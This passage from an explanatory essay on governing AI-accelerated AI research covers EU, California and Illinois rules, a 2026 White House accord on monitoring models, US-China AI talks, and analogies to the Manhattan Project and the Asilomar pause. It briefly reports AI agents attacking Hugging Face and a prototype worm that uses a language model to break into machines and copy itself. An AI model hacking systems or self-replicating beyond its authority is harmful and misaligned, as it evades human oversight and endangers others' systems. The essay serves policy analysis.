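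That threshold counts only training, so a company could run an existing model fifty times faster without coming any closer to it. The EU's AI Act also exempts most research and testing before a model reaches the market. A company that used a model only to speed up its own research, and never offered it in Europe, would probably escape most of these rules.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers more of what happens inside a company. Large developers must publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. If they assess the catastrophic risks of using their models internally, they must also regularly send summaries of those assessments to the state. A developer that found its sped-up research dangerous would therefore have to report the danger, but the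 Act would not require it to slow down.

Illinois has chosen audits. An outside auditor can find problems that a company would rather not report. But the auditor needs a written standard to judge the company against, so lawmakers would first have to decide what pace is safe. Toner and colleagues noted in January 2026 that the early transparency laws didn't focus on signs that AI was taking over AI research. They warned that research could speed up enormously in secret, with few visible effects until the resulting systems began operating outside the company.

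### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. The one-page accord is voluntary, and Trump called it self-policing, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Each company promises to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and for attempts to break into other systems. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor checks the company, and a board committee oversees the arrangement.

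Under the accord, monitoring applies during training, which the EU's law mostly leaves out, as well as after release. But companies face no penalty for breaking the accord. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reports that the White House was considering whether to give it legal force.

Officials and the companies met again on 3 December and set some dates for the companies' promises, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by 31 December. They committed to minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, and will aim to have the board committees meet by then. The dates make the promises easier to check, since outsiders can see whether a company has named an auditor by the deadline.

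None of the steps limits how fast a company may do research, and Trump has opposed that idea directly. In a speech in Shenzhen on 19 November, he accepted that AI has some bad elements and needs care, but promised not to allow any "globalist" regulation that could control or restrain it, as Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ* reports. In October he set up a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Its stated purpose is to keep America in the lead, though it must also report on AI's risks within 120 days, or by about the beginning of February.

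### Washington and Beijing

The United States and China, which have the most advanced AI industries, agreed in September 2026 to talk about the dangers of AI. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington, and each side then published its own account. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts, which differ little except in the name.

| | White House | Chinese government |
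|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | Super Intelligence Dialogue | AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits | Risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incidents | A channel between the two governments | A channel between the two governments |
| The term "super intelligence" | The leaders agreed to use it | China respects the US wording |

The last row combines the White House's claim, from The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), with the Chinese foreign ministry's reply, from Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. China's commerce ministry said that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng would lead the dialogue. According to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*, the two sides had already held a first session during trade talks that month.

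The US and China both have a reason to want the incident channel, even if neither will slow down. OpenAI took a week to work out that its own agents had carried out the July attack on Hugging Face. If the target had been a Chinese ministry, officials in Beijing might have spent that week blaming the US government. A quick message through the channel could correct such a mistake, but only once somebody in Washington knew whose agents were responsible.

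Bessent gave a fuller list of aims on 10 November, saying he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping them under human control. He also warned against illusions about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Six days later the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. China objected and threatened countermeasures.

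The exchange due by November appears to have taken place around Trump and Xi's meeting in Shenzhen on the 19th. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for the countries to coordinate on safety and keep AI under human control. The Chinese account promised more cooperation on AI, while the US had not published its own account a day later, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* reported that the details of the incident channel had yet to be settled.

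Bessent announced the most specific result on 20 November, when he told CNBC that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This is broader than Xi's 2024 agreement with President Biden, which covered only the use of nuclear weapons. But it has the same weakness as rules requiring human involvement in research. An officer who has five seconds to approve an AI system's plan still counts as involved, and neither country can easily check what the other's officers do.

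Neither government has announced a limit on the pace of research. The talks could still make one more likely later, because a limit would require inspectors who agree on how to test a model and officials who know whom to call. Sharing test methods would help inspectors begin to agree. Neither side would lose much of its lead by sharing them, which may be why both were willing to discuss it.

### A few data centres or many firms?

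Governments could more easily limit a speed-up that happened in a few very large data centres. Inspectors could visit all of them, and an agreement would need only a few signatures. The danger in the race model is also lower with fewer competitors. If hundreds of firms in dozens of countries ran fast researchers, a single firm that refused to join an agreement could undo much of its benefit.

This advantage would probably not last, because improving software reduces the number of chips a given group of researchers needs. If efficiency doubles every six months, the 200,000 researchers who needed two million chips would need only 125,000 chips after two years. Those chips would draw under 90 megawatts, which many ordinary data centres can supply. Some AI systems already need far less. Clark describes a prototype computer worm, built by researchers at the University of Toronto and elsewhere,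 that runs a freely available language model on a single chip in a machine it has taken over. In roughly 37 per cent of attempts, it found a weakness, broke in and copied itself. The worm does no research, but inspectors who looked only for large buildings would miss it.

Concentrating the research in one place could weaken oversight. Chan and colleagues point out that a company with far fewer human researchers could leave decisions about dangerous abilities to a handful of people, with few checks on them. Outsiders would also know less, because independent researchers can find faults in similar systems that many firms sell, but can't test a system that one company keeps to itself. If the government ran the data centres, it would have to police a project that it also wanted to use to get ahead of its rivals.

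A speed-up confined to a few data centres would be the easiest kind to slow down if outsiders inspected them. Without inspection, this arrangement might be worse than a crowded market, because the public might not learn of a dangerous speed-up until it was over.

### The bomb and the bacteria

The Genesis order compares its mission with the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. That project is the standard example of a scientific race that nobody stopped. In early 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard tried to slow the race by asking colleagues not to publish results that might lead to a bomb, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published theirs anyway. American physicists began withholding such papers the next year. By then governments feared that Germany was ahead, and the United States eventually spent about $2 billion on the project, which employed about 130,000 people at its peak.

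By the end of 1944, Allied investigators had found that Germany was not close to building a bomb. Only one scientist, Joseph Rotblat, is known to have left the Manhattan Project for that reason. Fear of a German bomb had started the project, but by 1944 its budgets, its factories and the war against Japan kept it going. Plans to put atomic energy under international control failed in 1946, partly because the United States and the Soviet Union couldn't agree on inspection, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

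The comparison holds better for how governments behave when they can't see what a rival is doing than for the technology itself. An AI that does research may help build a better one, whereas a bomb doesn't help anyone design the next bomb. Bombs also need rare materials and enormous plants, while anyone who steals the file of a trained model can run it on ordinary AI chips. Governments today also know much more about their rivals' progress than the Allies knew about Germany's, because most leading AI models are on sale.

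Biologists did manage to pause some of their own research. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They worried that bacteria with new genes might spread disease. Researchers largely complied, and in February 1975 about 150 people met at Asilomar in California and replaced the pause with rules that matched the precautions to the risk of each experiment. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health made similar rules a condition of its grants.

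Several things made this pause easier than pausing AI research would be. Few laboratories could do the experiments, and most relied on public grants, so the people who wrote the rules could also withhold funding. Waiting delayed the scientists' work by some months but lost them very little income. They also expected to make the experiments safer by using weakened bacteria that would die outside the laboratory. They postponed only particular experiments, so the rest of biology continued at full speed.

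Even so, the pause bound only those who chose to join. In the same years, the Soviet Union was secretly setting up a large biological weapons programme that used genetic engineering. In 1972 it had signed a treaty banning such weapons, but the treaty did not provide for inspections.

The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 resemble the early months of the biologists' pause, since each company stopped specific work after noticing a specific danger. A longer or wider pause would need a means of enforcement, which research grants provided for the biologists. AI companies don't depend on public money, but they depend on advanced chips from a few suppliers, and a government could make inspection a condition of buying those chips. The US rules of November use the chip supply in a similar way, but they are meant to hold back China's AI industry, and American companies can go as fast as before.
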